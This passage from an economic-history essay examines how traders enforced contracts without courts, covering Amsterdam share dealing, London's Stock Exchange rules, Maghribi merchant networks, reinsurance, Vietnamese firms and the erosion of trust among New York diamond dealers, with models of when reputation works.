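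The ducaton trade also shows the limits of reputation. It began in 1683 and disappeared after the crash of August 1688, when the price of a full share fell from about 560 to 460. Someone who had bought one ducaton share at the top would have owed 300 guilders, more than a labourer earned in a year.

Stringham doubts that religious or social ties did much to keep traders honest, noting that only about 50 of the 500 licensed brokers were Jewish at the end of the century. But brokers arranged deals between traders, and the traders were the ones who had to pay. Portuguese Jews dominated share trading from the 1660s. Notaries' records from 1672 suggest that Jews and Christians each preferred to make forward contracts within their own community, though they often did less risky business with each other. Community ties therefore probably mattered more than the count of brokers suggests.

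### What the courts did enforce

Stringham calls this trade extralegal, meaning outside the law. The description fits short sales and ducaton shares, but it fits options less well because judges seem to have treated them inconsistently. De la Vega says judges often released the buyer of an option but held the seller to it.

In the rest of the market, traders used contracts the law would enforce. Buying a share outright was legal, and so was a forward contract with a seller who owned the share. The Court of Holland, which heard appeals from Amsterdam's city court, decided a series of disputes about such deals in the market's first decades.

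In 1609 Pieter Overlander received a fake share. He had bought it forward from Abraham Abelijn, who had bought from Dirck Semeij, who had bought from Maerten de Meijere. To save trouble, they had Hans Bouwer transfer a share directly to Overlander. The company's bookkeeper had knowingly recorded a share that did not exist. Overlander sued Abelijn, Abelijn sued Semeij, and so on back along the chain. The city court made Overlander swear that Abelijn had promised him a sound share. In 1614 the Court of Holland ruled for the buyers without requiring an oath, because anyone who bought a share forward could expect to get a real one.

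In another case that year, Abelijn had taken over a forward contract from Daniel van Genegen, and the original seller refused to deliver the share. The court held that Van Genegen and the original seller were each responsible for delivering it. A buyer could therefore accept a resold contract from a stranger with less risk, since he had a claim on two people.

A third ruling protected buyers from other people's unpaid debts. Allert van Balck transferred a share to Jan Hendricksz. Rotgans in 1610, but Bouwer, who was supposed to pay most of the money, fled from his creditors. Van Balck asked for the share back and lost in three courts, the last in 1622. If he had won, anyone who bought a share would have risked an earlier owner reclaiming it.

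These rulings probably helped the market grow. The company recorded about one share transfer a day in 1609 and almost two a day in 1639. But it also began paying regular dividends in the 1620s, so the rulings can't explain all of the growth.

Traders sometimes made their own rules even for contracts the courts would enforce. The courts allowed a buyer to put off settling a forward and then demand the share months later, once the price had risen. From the 1630s, traders expected each other to settle within about three weeks. Judges ignored this custom in the early 1640s, but traders kept to it. By the end of the 1680s, their printed contracts included a fine of 7.50 guilders a day for settling a standard share late.

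Lawsuits were also slow. *The Past and Future of Exchanges as Regulators* (Stringham, 2016) cites an estimate that cases that went to the Court of Holland took three and a half to twelve years. A trader who needed his money quickly therefore had good reason to care about his partner's reputation, even when the contract was legally enforceable.

### How often buyers used the ban

The courts cancelled short sales when buyers asked. In 1633 Severijn Haeck got out of a contract with Andries Polster by proving that Polster had not owned the share while the contract was running. Polster had offered him a share as soon as he heard about the lawsuit, but the court cancelled the contract anyway.

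Sebastiaen da Cunha did the same to nine sellers after the price collapse of 1665. The sellers failed to appear in court four times, presumably because they knew they would lose, and in 1667 the court declared all the contracts void. One of the sellers, Joan Corver, had been a judge in Amsterdam's city court the year before.

These are the only two buyers in the Court of Holland's archives who are known to have escaped losses this way. That is weak evidence that others kept their word, since the city court's records are lost and a seller with a hopeless case had little reason to appeal. Notaries' records are more informative, because a buyer who wanted to use the ban would normally begin by sending a notary to demand that the seller show his account in the company's books. Notaries recorded many such demands around 1610, when buyers were worried about missing the first dividend, but hardly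 any later.

Even traders who ran out of money rarely used the ban. Balthasar da Cunha, one of the largest traders on the exchange, was in financial trouble in June 1672 and signed over two houses and a share to another man, but he did not try to escape his forward contracts. When Frans Pardicque became insolvent in 1688, he let the people he had traded with claim against his estate. Both men may have hoped to trade again, and a bankrupt who had tried to pay would find it easier to return.

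In 1672, however, France and its allies attacked the Dutch Republic, and the share price fell to 280, half its level the previous July. Several buyers openly told their sellers that they would rely on the ban. Antonio Lopes de Castro Gago had agreed in January to buy two shares at about 486. By May the price was 325, and he stood to lose almost 10,000 guilders. He answered that the sellers had sold him nothing but "air".

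One default could easily lead to others, because active traders tried to balance their purchases with sales. Suppose a trader has bought a share forward at 490 and sold one at 495 for the same date. If the price falls to 315, he owes 5,250 guilders on the first contract and is due 5,400 on the second, so he makes 150. If his buyer defaults, he loses 5,250 instead. Although he took little risk on the price, he now has a strong reason to default too.

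The crash of 1688 did not produce a similar wave of refusals. The price fell by about a quarter between August and October, compared with a half in 1672, so fewer traders would have gained by giving up their reputations.

### Trading clubs and an exchange open to anyone

By the 1670s, many of the most active traders were meeting in clubs. One, the Collegie vande Actionisten ("company of share traders"), met in the evenings at an inn between the exchange and Dam Square. Its members dealt with each other often and could quickly learn who had failed to pay. The clubs could also expel members who defaulted.

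The account books of Jacob Athias and Manuel Levy Duarte show how much business people did in the clubs. In 1683 and 1684, the two partners traded forwards worth between 200,000 and 2 million guilders a month, but they never held more than one standard share in the company's books. They usually bought about as much as they sold. Because they could not have owned most of the shares they were selling, courts would not have enforced those sales. They also regularly traded forwards with Christians in the clubs, which seems to have been rare elsewhere.

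This is the best evidence that traders could do without courts, but it supports a different account from Stringham's. He writes that Amsterdam's brokers had no formal rules and could not exclude cheats, so they had to rely on word of mouth. A club that expels people is more like the diamond dealers' bourse. The resemblance may extend to committees that settled disputes, but the evidence for these is indirect. The word *collegie* suggests a governing body, and both the tulip traders of the 1630s and the share traders' settlement meetings of the eighteenth century had one.

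A club could not keep anyone out of the wider market. De Jong, Jonker and Poukens (2022), in *From free-for-all to self-governing monopoly*, explain that the exchange building belonged to the city and was open to everyone for a small payment to the poor. If the buyer in the earlier example could still do half his usual business there after a club expelled him, expulsion would cost him only 1,800 guilders, and he would default once the price had fallen 60 points rather than 120.

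Some people evidently kept trading despite a bad reputation. In a letter from the early 1720s, the Englishman George Morton Pitt described traders on the Amsterdam exchange who bought forward contracts and refused to pay if they lost. Local merchants avoided them, but foreigners didn't know to. De Jong and colleagues also find signs that many people broke forward and option contracts when prices collapsed in September 1720. By 1722 traders had adopted detailed settlement rules, including a way to resolve disputes.

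When a trader didn't trust his partner, he could also ask for collateral. A wealthy lender might advance 12,000 guilders on a share worth 15,000 and have the share transferred to his own name until the borrower repaid him. If the borrower defaulted, the lender could sell the share, losing money only if its price had fallen by more than a fifth. This worked because the law recognised the lender as the share's owner. Kadens found this kind of security in older credit markets.

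### From London's coffee houses to a members' exchange

London's share traders lost their place in the Royal Exchange after Parliament restricted the number of brokers in 1696. They moved to the streets and coffee houses around Change Alley, especially Jonathan's and Garraway's, which were open to anybody.

In 1720, the price of shares in the South Sea Company soared and then collapsed, and many buyers stopped paying. Some may not have been breaking their word. According to Shea's *Financial Market Analysis Can Go Mad*, people who subscribed for new shares had contracts with a built-in option to default, and they understood this. A list of buyers who stopped paying would therefore overstate how many had cheated.

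Other quarrels ended in court. Shea's chapter on Sir George Caswall's case against the Duke of Portland, in Atack and Neal's *The Origins and Development of Financial Markets and Institutions*, deals with contracts and lawsuits that followed the bubble. Reputation had evidently not settled every dispute, even between a knight and a duke. But these contracts came before the main legal ban, so the lawsuits can't show how traders behaved once the courts had stopped enforcing such contracts.

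That ban was the *Stock Jobbing Act 1733*, usually known as Barnard's Act after Sir John Barnard, the member of Parliament who promoted it. It applied to contracts made from June 1734. Its first section voided options, along with bets on the price of shares or government debt. Stringham describes the Act as banning forward contracts too.

In one respect the Act went further than the Dutch ban, which let a losing buyer refuse to pay. Someone who had already paid for an option in London could sue within six months to recover his premium, plus double his legal costs. If he had bought an option for £50 and the price moved against him, he could let it lapse and then demand the £50 back, leaving the seller unpaid for the risk he had taken.

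Stringham says these contracts were unenforceable but not punishable. That may have been true in practice, but the Act was meant to punish people who made them. Its fourth section applies to anyone who makes such a contract, except people who sue to recover their premium. They would not need an exception unless everyone else faced a penalty.

Traders kept making contracts that the law would not enforce. In his lectures on jurisprudence, which survive in a report dated 1766, Adam Smith said that the law had "proved ineffectual". He compared share traders to gamblers, who paid large debts punctually because otherwise nobody would play with them. A share trader who didn't pay "will be turned out", he said, and people in Change Alley would call him a lame duck. Smith gave no figures on how many traders paid.

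The brokers wanted more than nicknames. In 1761 the writer Thomas Mortimer reported that some of them wanted to shut out colleagues they thought less respectable. The next year, 150 brokers formed a club and paid to have Jonathan's to themselves. A broker they had excluded sued and won, because the coffee house had no right to keep him out. In 1773 the brokers bought a building of their own and soon named it the Stock Exchange, but anyone who paid the daily fee could enter until 1801, when it became a members' exchange.

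### The rules of 1812

The Stock Exchange published its first rulebook in 1812. A new applicant needed recommendations from two members who knew his circumstances, and every member had to reapply each year. Members took their disputes to arbitration first, and a committee of 30 elected members stepped in only if that failed. The exchange could expel a member for disgraceful conduct only if three quarters of the committee members voting agreed. A member who defaulted lost his place automatically.

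Anyone whose trading partner defaulted had to tell the committee. If he didn't, the exchange publicly posted his own name. This rule made it harder for traders to keep quiet about a debtor's troubles, as some of the merchants Kadens studied had done.

Another rule stopped a defaulter from collecting on his profitable contracts while refusing to pay on his losing ones. If he owed other members £5,000 and they owed him £4,000, the £4,000 went to his creditors, who shared it equally and recovered 80 percent of what he owed them. By contrast, an Amsterdam buyer who relied on the ban could keep his winnings from other deals.

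A defaulter could apply to rejoin the exchange if he handed over his accounts and a statement of what he owed. The exchange displayed his name for at least eight days so that members could object. If they reported that he had behaved dishonourably, the committee turned him down and wrote his name on the Black Board. These rules gave an honest trader ruined by a crash a reason to cooperate with his creditors, and made it harder for a dishonest trader to claim he had just been unlucky.

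Amsterdam took much longer to acquire such powers. Its first formal association of securities traders dates from the late 1780s. De Jong and colleagues judge it weak because the exchange was still open to all and dissenters could carry on as before unless other traders pressured them or, at times, used physical force.

The rulebook shows how London's brokers meant to treat defaulters, but not how many members paid what they owed. Smith's remark is about the best evidence Stringham has for the years between Barnard's Act and the move to a members' exchange, when reputation had the least support from other means of enforcement.

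### Replacing the law or filling its gaps

Reputation replaced legal enforcement for some contracts in these markets and supplemented it for others. Athias and Levy Duarte could not have relied on a court to enforce their short sales, but they still traded on an enormous scale for years because fear of exclusion took the place of legal enforcement. Traders in lawful forwards could go to court, and they used their own rules, such as the three-week limit on settling, where the courts were slow or unhelpful.

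Even the void contracts relied indirectly on the law. A short seller had to buy a share in order to deliver it, and the courts had made sure that an earlier owner could not reclaim it. In London, the brokers could not shut anyone out of a coffee house, but they gained more control once they had their own building.

Share traders also benefited from knowing the legal risk in advance. They had known since 1610 that a buyer might repudiate a short sale, so they could choose their partners with that risk in mind, and their market survived the defaults of 1672. By contrast, when tulip prices collapsed in 1637, Dutch buyers and sellers went to court expecting help, but judges refused to hear them. Confidence in the tulip trade collapsed too.

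It is hard to say how much of the traders' honesty came only from wanting to keep making unenforceable contracts. The same people often bought shares outright, borrowed against them and traded other goods. A trader who repudiated a short sale could lose all of that business, including the part that courts protected. Traders who made only unenforceable contracts would have had less to lose by breaking them.

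## How small and closed must the group be?

An Amsterdam share trader whose club expelled him could still do business on the open exchange. A New York diamond dealer had more to lose, because expulsion shut him out of bourses around the world. Comparisons like this have led many legal scholars to associate private ordering with small, closed groups. The cases point to six narrower conditions:

1. Traders have a persistent identity, a name or mark that lets others trace past conduct to the same party. The diamond club posted photographs of members who did not pay. Edward Moore got round this condition by having William Barkam buy goods for him without mentioning his name.
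2. News of cheating travels fast, and people believe it. According to figures from Goldberg that Bernstein cites, more than half of the Maghribi transactions described outside the postal network led to a loss or a complaint about the overseas agent.
3. Traders agree on what counts as cheating. The cotton associations wrote detailed rules for this purpose.
4. Traders expect enough future business to make honesty worthwhile. American whalers began taking each other to court at about the time their industry started to decline.
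5. Leaving the group is costly, and the group controls who joins. A diamond broker who stole would lose his place in his religious community, but Frank Ellis could ignore his neighbours in Shasta County and eventually move away.
6. Members are willing to punish. Greif's merchants refused to hire a known cheat because he would have needed higher pay to stay honest. Martin Delafallia protected a forger who owed him money.

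Ellickson's close-knit group meets most of these conditions at once, so we can't tell from Shasta County which conditions matter. They are easier to tell apart when a group grows.

### Why honesty weakens as the trading world grows

Dixit models traders spread around a circle, each of whom meets one random partner and then another. A trader meets distant people less often but gains more from dealing with them. He is tempted to cheat his first partner, but he will do worse in the second meeting if the second partner has heard about it. The news is less likely to reach people who live far from the victim.

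In a small circle, news of cheating reaches enough people to keep everyone honest. Beyond a critical size, traders start to cheat their most distant partners. As the circle grows further, they usually start to cheat closer partners too.

To see why, suppose a trader's most distant partner lives directly across the circle. If the circle grows, two people now live at that distance from him, one on each side, with newcomers between them. Cheating the one on his left becomes safer, because the one on his right may never hear of it. But he also has more to lose, since cheating puts profitable deals with the newcomers at risk. In Dixit's calculations, the first effect is larger for plausible values.

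Suppose an honest deal earns a trader 10 dinars with a next-door neighbour and 27 with someone two days' journey away, whom he is about a seventh as likely to meet. The table applies Dixit's formula to circles of three sizes. The distances over which honesty holds are illustrative assumptions, and the last column assumes a court that makes everyone honest at a cost of 6 dinars per trader.

| Distance to the farthest partner | Honesty holds within | Average gain without a court | Average gain with a court |
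|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | 14.6 dinars | 8.6 dinars |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 11.1 dinars | 10.4 dinars |
| 4 days | 1 day | 8.0 dinars | 11.6 dinars |

In the middle-sized world, reputation no longer works well, but a court is not yet worth its cost. In the largest world, traders would willingly pay for a court, but they would still be worse off than in the smallest. With these numbers, the gain with a court never rises above 14 dinars, however large the world becomes.

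These results depend on how quickly news fades with distance, so better communication raises the critical size. Dixit also acknowledges that the model compares worlds of different sizes without following one as it grows.

### How a better court can break a private bargain

A growing group could turn to the courts, but courts that improve only partly can leave traders worse off. Dixit bases this argument on a model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. A formal contract can depend only on facts a court can check, such as how many bales arrived. An informal deal can also depend on things that only the two traders know, such as how hard an overseas agent tried to get a good price, so it is usually worth more to both sides.

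Take the agent who earns 10 dinars a season and can gain an extra 60 by cheating. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying honest is worth 100 dinars to him, counting the current season. If the courts are useless and nobody will hire a known cheat, cheating is worth 70, so he stays honest.

Now suppose the courts improve enough for him to earn 4 dinars a season under formal contracts, even after he has cheated. Merchants can use him on those terms because they no longer need to trust him. This fallback is worth 36 dinars today, which raises the value of cheating to 106. Merchants foresee this and stop offering him the informal deal, so he earns 4 dinars a season instead of 10. If formal contracts paid him only 3 dinars a season, cheating would be worth 97 and the informal deal would survive.

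The problem disappears if the courts improve enough to make formal contracts worth as much as informal ones, or if they can recover enough of the stolen 60 dinars. Dixit's warning therefore applies to reforms that give cheats a better fallback without making the original fraud much less profitable.

Some evidence suggests that courts displace some private arrangements more than others. McMillan and Woodruff (2000), in *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order*, used surveys of firms in Vietnam and five formerly communist countries in Europe. They found that social networks and informal gossip substituted for courts, while business networks and trade associations worked alongside them. This fits the idea that better courts weaken gossip, but it doesn't show that firms lost trade as a result.

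### Clusters joined by a few bridges

The Maghribi traders seem to have kept news moving over distances at which Dixit's model would predict trouble. Bernstein argues from about 200 of their letters that the traders formed a small-world network. In such a network, people belong to tightly connected clusters, and a few ties between clusters are enough to link almost any two people through a short chain.

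Traders in each centre formed a cluster, meeting at markets, auctions and the synagogue, where they heard gossip with almost no effort. A few large merchants connected the centres. Ibn Awkal and later Nahray ben Nissim exchanged letters from Fustat with the Taherti family of Tunisia and with contacts in Sicily. Many towns also had a Merchants' Representative, an established trader who stored goods and sometimes settled disputes. He also handled letters, so he could see who had stopped writing to whom.

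Suppose an agent in Palermo sells goods for 100 dinars and reports 80. On Bernstein's account, the news could travel like this:

1. The merchant in Fustat checks the price against letters from his other contacts in Palermo.
2. If he decides that the agent lied, he tells other traders in Fustat.
3. A merchant with contacts abroad, such as Nahray, mentions it in his letters to Tunisia and Sicily.
4. The people who receive these letters tell others in their own towns, or wait until somebody asks.
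5. Each merchant who hears the story decides for himself whether to hire the agent.

Most traders never need to hear about most cheats, because they can ask before they make a deal. A trader in Tunisia who wanted to know about a man in Fustat could ask a Taherti, who could ask Nahray.

News can reach every trader in a group even if most of them don't know each other. Suppose there are 30 towns with 100 traders each. Connecting every trader directly to every other would take about 4.5 million ties. If people know only the traders in their own town, and one merchant in each town knows his counterparts in the other 29, about 149,000 ties are enough. A message between any two traders then passes through at most two other people. Short chains also help with accuracy, since stories change as people retell them.

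An agent's punishment depended on whom he had cheated. The traders called a person's standing and connections *jah*, and Ibn Awkal had more of it than anyone else in his generation. One of his associates complained that "letters filled with condemnation" had reached everyone. Ibn Awkal's nephew, after losing money on his uncle's flax, put his own profits into their partnership to make up for the loss.

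A trader who lost his contacts in mid-career would have found them hard to replace. He typically dealt with about 50 people at a time, and he had to form the closest of these relationships face to face. He had met many of them as an apprentice, while travelling for an older merchant who could vouch for him. To start again, he would have had to travel for years without good references. He therefore had a lot to lose by leaving his network, even if no group had the power to expel him.

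Maghribi merchants could also discipline people outside their network. A Muslim carrier who stole from one merchant could lose the business of others who heard about it. For this to work, the merchants had to talk to each other.

But we can learn little from the letters about how well the network worked for ordinary traders. About 85 percent of the letters went to Ibn Awkal, Nahray or other Fustat merchants who dealt directly with those two, the people an agent would least want to offend. Bernstein warns that the letters may therefore make reputation look more effective than it was. Small traders had little power over large ones, and both Ibn Awkal and Nahray often neglected their correspondents' business. Large merchants did not always punish each other either. When Ibn Awkal sent silver to the Tahertis to forward to Spain, they melted it down for their own use, and the two families kept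 trading with each other for at least four more years.

Kali, in *Social Embeddedness and Economic Governance*, is less optimistic about such networks. In his model, traders start on a ring, connected only to their nearest neighbours, and he then replaces some of these ties with random ones to people farther away. The first few replacements shorten the chains between traders while the clusters stay tight. With more replacements, the clusters break up, and fewer of the people a cheat meets know his record. Past a certain threshold, cooperation can collapse unless an outside body supplies information or enforcement.

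Kali finds support in Jean Ensminger's study of the Orma people of Kenya. Cooperation among the Orma collapsed as they dealt more with other groups and recovered gradually as formal institutions developed.

The two accounts are compatible, because the long-distance ties in Kali's are random, while those in Bernstein's run through prominent merchants whom everyone in town could identify and ask. A group can probably grow large if its long-distance dealings go through people like these.

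### Reinsurers who built their own network

Reinsurance companies had to build their clusters from nothing, unlike the Maghribi traders, who shared a religion and, most of them, a family history of migration. Reinsurers sell insurance to other insurers, taking on part of their risks in return for a share of the premiums. Blanchard's *Sustaining Informal Contracting in Reinsurance* describes how firms long made these complex, high-stakes deals with a handshake, notes on a napkin or a document of a couple of pages, often leaving important terms open. Industry experts judged any disputes by a standard of "utmost good faith".

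The firms shared no ethnic or religious community, and no trade association coordinated the punishment of cheats. In her account, they began with deals that gave both sides similar incentives and required them to be open about what they were doing. An insurer that keeps part of every risk it passes on, for instance, loses money along with the reinsurer if it chooses bad risks. As trust grew, firms invested more in the relationship and formed ties with several other companies, so news about each firm's conduct could spread easily. They could then make riskier deals than shared incentives alone would have supported.

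Reinsurance is good evidence that traders can build a network through business alone, but weaker evidence that the network's size doesn't matter. A fairly small number of well-travelled executives seem to have known each other personally. Results varied so much from year to year that a reinsurance contract normally paid off only over a long period, which gave both sides a reason to stay in it. The expert arbitrators also performed some of the functions that an association performs in the cotton trade.

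Other industries have tried to create social ties on purpose. According to Bernstein, American lumbermen had quarrelsome business relationships and founded a fraternal society called the Concatenated Order of Hoo-Hoo. Its local clubs met each year at large gatherings where members' families could also become friends. A member expelled for disreputable business could no longer print the order's black cat on his letters.

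### A test on firms in Vietnam

It is hard to tell from histories like these how much a network adds to trust. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, tried to measure it by surveying 259 manufacturers outside the state sector, in Hanoi in 1995–96 and in Ho Chi Minh City in 1997. The median firm had 32 employees. Of the managers asked, 91 percent said a court could not enforce a contract with a customer.

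One study measured trust by the share of a bill that a customer paid after delivery, since a supplier who waits for payment takes a risk. The average across 224 relationships was 38 percent, but in almost half of them the supplier allowed no delay.

The table gives the main results, after adjusting for the type of industry and other differences between firms.

| Supplier's situation | Share of the bill paid after delivery |
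|---|---|
| First heard of the customer through other firms or a business association | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |
| Talks to the customer's other suppliers at least monthly | about 19 points higher |
| Has dealt with the customer for two years | about 14 points higher |
| Has its main competitor within a kilometre | 11 to 16 points lower |
| First heard of the customer through family | no clear difference |

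The result for nearby competitors supports the fourth condition. A customer who can easily buy elsewhere has less to lose by not paying, so suppliers trust him less.

Business contacts could help a supplier by telling him which customers are reliable or by punishing customers who default. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that the first benefit should fade as the supplier gets to know the customer, while the second should last. Customers the supplier had visited before the first sale received 10 points more credit after one year but only one point more after three, which fits the first pattern. For customers introduced through other firms, the advantage grew from 8 points after one year to 13 after four. McMillan and Woodruff concluded that suppliers were also using their contacts to punish defaulters. The changes over time were not statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive at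 best.

Firms with 50 or fewer employees gave 31 points more credit to customers whose other suppliers they talked to regularly, but larger firms gave such customers no more credit. Talking to other suppliers made no difference with foreign customers, perhaps because local gossip could not hurt them much. It is unclear whether the talk led to the credit, because a supplier who has given a lot of credit has more reason to ask around. The sample leaned towards successful firms and included only relationships that were still going.

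Even so, the survey counts against the idea that trust needs an ethnic or family group. Managers who spoke Chinese gave no more credit than others, although ethnic Chinese networks had dominated business in the south before communism. Belonging to a trade association that offered information or arbitration made no measurable difference either, though only 9 percent of firms did. In their 2000 article, McMillan and Woodruff compare several groups that kept order without an organisation. Ethnicity or geography limited membership in all of them except Vietnam's business networks.

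### Which conditions have substitutes

A small, closed group meets several of the six conditions without anyone arranging it. A larger or more open group has to find other ways to meet them, which is much easier for some conditions than others.

Traders seem to need a persistent identity, since none of these groups could have punished a cheat they couldn't recognise. But a stranger can rely on someone else's identity, as visitors to the diamond club did when a member vouched for them.

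Traders who rely on reputation alone also seem to need enough future trade. Collateral or a court can replace it, and traders can manage with less of it if they risk less at first. Managers in Vietnam described testing new customers over a few transactions before choosing which ones to concentrate on.

News of cheating has to reach the cheat's next partner before they make a deal, but it does not have to reach everyone or travel by gossip. American fish wholesalers used to lose money to buyers who didn't pay and then found another supplier. Neal Workman, an entrepreneur in Maine, started GoFish to collect their debts, then realised he could sell the names of bad payers "over and over and over". Wholesalers could look up a buyer online without knowing anyone who had dealt with him.

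Traders also need some agreement on what counts as cheating, though that agreement can come from very different sources. Cotton merchants used precise rules, while reinsurers used a vague standard and left its meaning to experts. Bernstein suggests that the Maghribi traders took their definitions of a partner's duties from Jewish and Islamic law.

Members willingly punish a cheat who is likely to cheat them too. If he is unlikely to cheat them, McMillan and Woodruff think the group may need an organisation to stop members from leaving the punishment to others.

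Controlled entry is the easiest condition to replace. Firms in Vietnam and the reinsurance industry managed without it by checking new partners and limiting how much those partners could make them lose. It matters more that a trader would lose a lot by leaving the group, but that loss can come from the value of his contacts, as it did for the Maghribis. If a cheat can replace those contacts quickly, the group needs another way to deter him, such as a deposit he would forfeit.

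## What makes these arrangements fail, and whom they shut out

New York's diamond dealers met most of the six conditions as well as any group. Even so, Richman (2017) finds in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that their trust in each other has eroded and that they have lost confidence in their industry's arbitration.

Dealers on 47th Street, the centre of the New York trade, say similar things. One recalls in Rapaport's *Profile* of the street that in the 1960s and 1970s the spoken word that closed a deal was more binding than a written contract, but "today a word is not as strong". This is weak evidence on its own, because people in many trades remember their youth this way. But Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, also reports that dealers were using state courts more, relying more on bank credit and selling through more integrated companies.

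Three causes are plausible. Dealers may have had less future trade to lose, heard less about each other's conduct, or stopped trusting the judges.

### Less trade to lose

New York's diamond dealers faced pressure from below and above. Richman's chapter *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, from around 2008, describes how Palanpuri Jains began opening large, low-cost cutting workshops in the 1980s. By the time he wrote, India employed more than 700,000 people to polish nine out of ten diamonds, while Israel's cutting industry was steadily declining.

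Meanwhile De Beers, which had always sold rough stones to middlemen, moved towards selling to the public. In 2000 it launched diamonds laser-inscribed with its logo, and in 2001 it formed a joint venture with the luxury group LVMH to open De Beers shops, where it could sell its own stones without the middlemen.

A dealer who expects his trade to shrink has less reason to protect his reputation, even before his income falls. Suppose he earns $10,000 a season. If he expects this to continue, his future trade is worth $90,000 today at a discount factor of 0.9 per season. If he expects his earnings to fall by a tenth every season, his future trade is worth about $42,600. He would then gain by running off with a $60,000 parcel that he would have paid for if he expected steady earnings.

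The De Beers cartel may have helped keep dealers honest by making their future trade more valuable. Gulati and Weidemaier ask how much monopolists help traders enforce promises without the law. Chaim Even-Zohar, a diamond-industry journalist whom Richman quotes, writes that by supporting prices, the cartel had long assured dealers of profits. By about 2008, De Beers controlled only around 65 percent of rough diamond production.

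This explanation fits the timing, but nobody has shown that dealers with shrinking businesses defaulted more often. Family and religious ties were still useful in global trade, since the Palanpuris succeeded by relying on them.

It is also unclear whether De Beers's new strategy came before or after the loss of trust. The reasons Richman's chapter suggests for the strategy are better cutting technology, the internet and competition from other mines, and do not include distrust among dealers. But his book *Stateless Commerce* (2017) describes trust and vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production and sale, as "substitutes for each other". De Beers could therefore have weakened trust by taking trade from the dealers, or adopted the strategy because they no longer trusted each other.

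### News that left out the fraud

News of defaults does not seem to have slowed. By 2009 the New York club's notices went to 22 other bourses, a few more than around 1990. But dealers increasingly traded with people from other ethnic networks, whom they knew less about. Richman points out that a network can discipline only its own members. Each network has a reason to punish a member who cheats outsiders, because its other members want the outsiders' business, but punishment becomes harder to organise as the networks grow.

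The notices also said very little. They gave the debtor's name, the date of the ruling and the amount he owed. In *Failed Leadership* (2008), Even-Zohar alleges that this kept members from learning about a serious fraud, which he says worked like this:

1. A dealer he calls G. had a connection to corrupt graders at the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), whose certificates affect what a diamond is worth.
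2. A partner, K., gave G. large stones that already had certificates. G. used bribes to get better ones, and they split the extra profit.
3. G. ran short of money, sold some of the stones and kept the proceeds.
4. K. complained to the New York club. Its arbitrators heard the details of the scheme and ruled for K.
5. The club did not warn its members, other bourses or the GIA.

Even-Zohar relied partly on unnamed sources. The club officer in charge of arbitration told him that the case predated his tenure and that he would never tolerate arbitration of criminal matters. If Even-Zohar's account is right, buyers who read a notice that G. owed K. money would not have learned from it that some of the certificates were false. The secrecy that protected honest dealers from damaging rumours would also have protected people who bribed graders.

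A more recent case shows that even a history of fraud may not keep a dealer out of the trade. Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024) describes a Manhattan dealer with a record of gemstone fraud whom prosecutors accused of inviting other dealers to his shop and swapping their diamonds for laboratory-grown stones with forged GIA inscriptions. Two of the diamonds were worth $185,000 and $75,000. It isn't clear whether the other dealers hadn't heard about his past or knew and dealt with him anyway.

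### Doubt about the judges

Some dealers had also stopped expecting a fair hearing. In *Arbitration Justice in Absentia* (2008), Even-Zohar discusses a $640,000 award by the New York club's arbitrators. According to a passage Richman quotes from the article, some bourse members believed an Israeli panel would always rule against a New Yorker, and a New York panel against an Israeli. Other people complained that arbitrators had ruled against them without properly notifying them of the case.

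Outsiders had even more reason to worry. In 2002 Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Texas, left a 25.4-carat diamond worth at least $1.5 million with a New York broker for advice on cutting it. The broker refused to return it, saying he was holding it as security for about $200,000 of stones Stettner had bought on credit. When Stettner sued, the broker argued that only the club could hear the case. The club's chairman, who had a separate dispute with Stettner, testified for the broker. In 2006 the court kept the case and ordered the broker to return the diamond, which he did.

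Expulsion, the club's main threat, can lose its force when members distrust the arbitrators. Even-Zohar told Richman in 2008 that members were resigning so that nobody could force them into arbitration. Expulsion doesn't deter members who already want to leave, and each resignation makes membership less valuable to those who stay.

There is more direct evidence for these doubts than for the other two causes, but much of it comes from Even-Zohar, whom Richman also relies on. The club disputed some of Even-Zohar's criticism. After he warned that a plan to abolish term limits could produce a president for life, a reply on IDEX Online said the board had backed the plan by 11 votes to one in a secret ballot, and that the plan still needed approval from two thirds of the members voting.

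Bourses may also be able to win back confidence. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reports that Israel's diamond exchange decided to have a retired judge preside over disputes worth $400,000 or more. An attorney who had handled many arbitrations told the magazine that the New York club had done "a great job of restoring credibility" to its tribunal. Israel's reform gave up some of the benefit of expert decision-makers to get a judge who does no business in the trade.

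The courts themselves may be another cause. In the model in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014), the existence of courts weakens community enforcement. This could help explain why dealers turned to the courts, but not why trust declined when it did, because New York had working courts throughout the years dealers remember fondly.

### When a boycott of cheats may be illegal

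When diamond dealers jointly refuse to trade with a cheat, they are also competitors shutting out a rival. US antitrust law has long treated such group boycotts as illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without considering their benefits. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", the court weighs those benefits against the harm.

The closest precedent, in Richman's view, is a 1941 Supreme Court case about a guild of fashion designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were protecting their rights, but the Court refused to consider whether the boycott was reasonable. It said they could not join together to punish copying even if copying were illegal in every state. In 1914 the Court had ruled against lumber retailers who merely circulated a list of wholesalers selling directly to the public, because the list's obvious purpose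 was to get those wholesalers boycotted.

The diamond club can answer that its rules do not require members to avoid anyone. Richman doubts that this would be enough, because a dealer who turns down a profitable deal with an expelled member is acting against his own interest, which suggests an unspoken agreement. Greif's hiring model offers a possible defence, since merchants in it avoid hiring a known cheat to save money. Courts have also allowed competitors to share credit records as long as each decides for itself whether to lend. But the merchants' saving depends on each expecting the others to refuse to hire the cheat, so a court might still suspect an agreement.

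Even without a boycott, the club could get into legal trouble for excluding people. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news service owned by newspapers, because its membership rules kept out its members' rivals, who needed its reports to compete. A diamond dealer may need the club's good opinion as much as those newspapers needed the reports.

The law has become somewhat less strict. In 1998 the Supreme Court said that the per se rule applies only to certain group boycotts, and it has judged many joint ventures under the rule of reason. But Richman writes that, as of 2009, the Court had not accepted the weakness of ordinary courts as a reason to let competitors punish someone themselves.

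### The dealer who published prices

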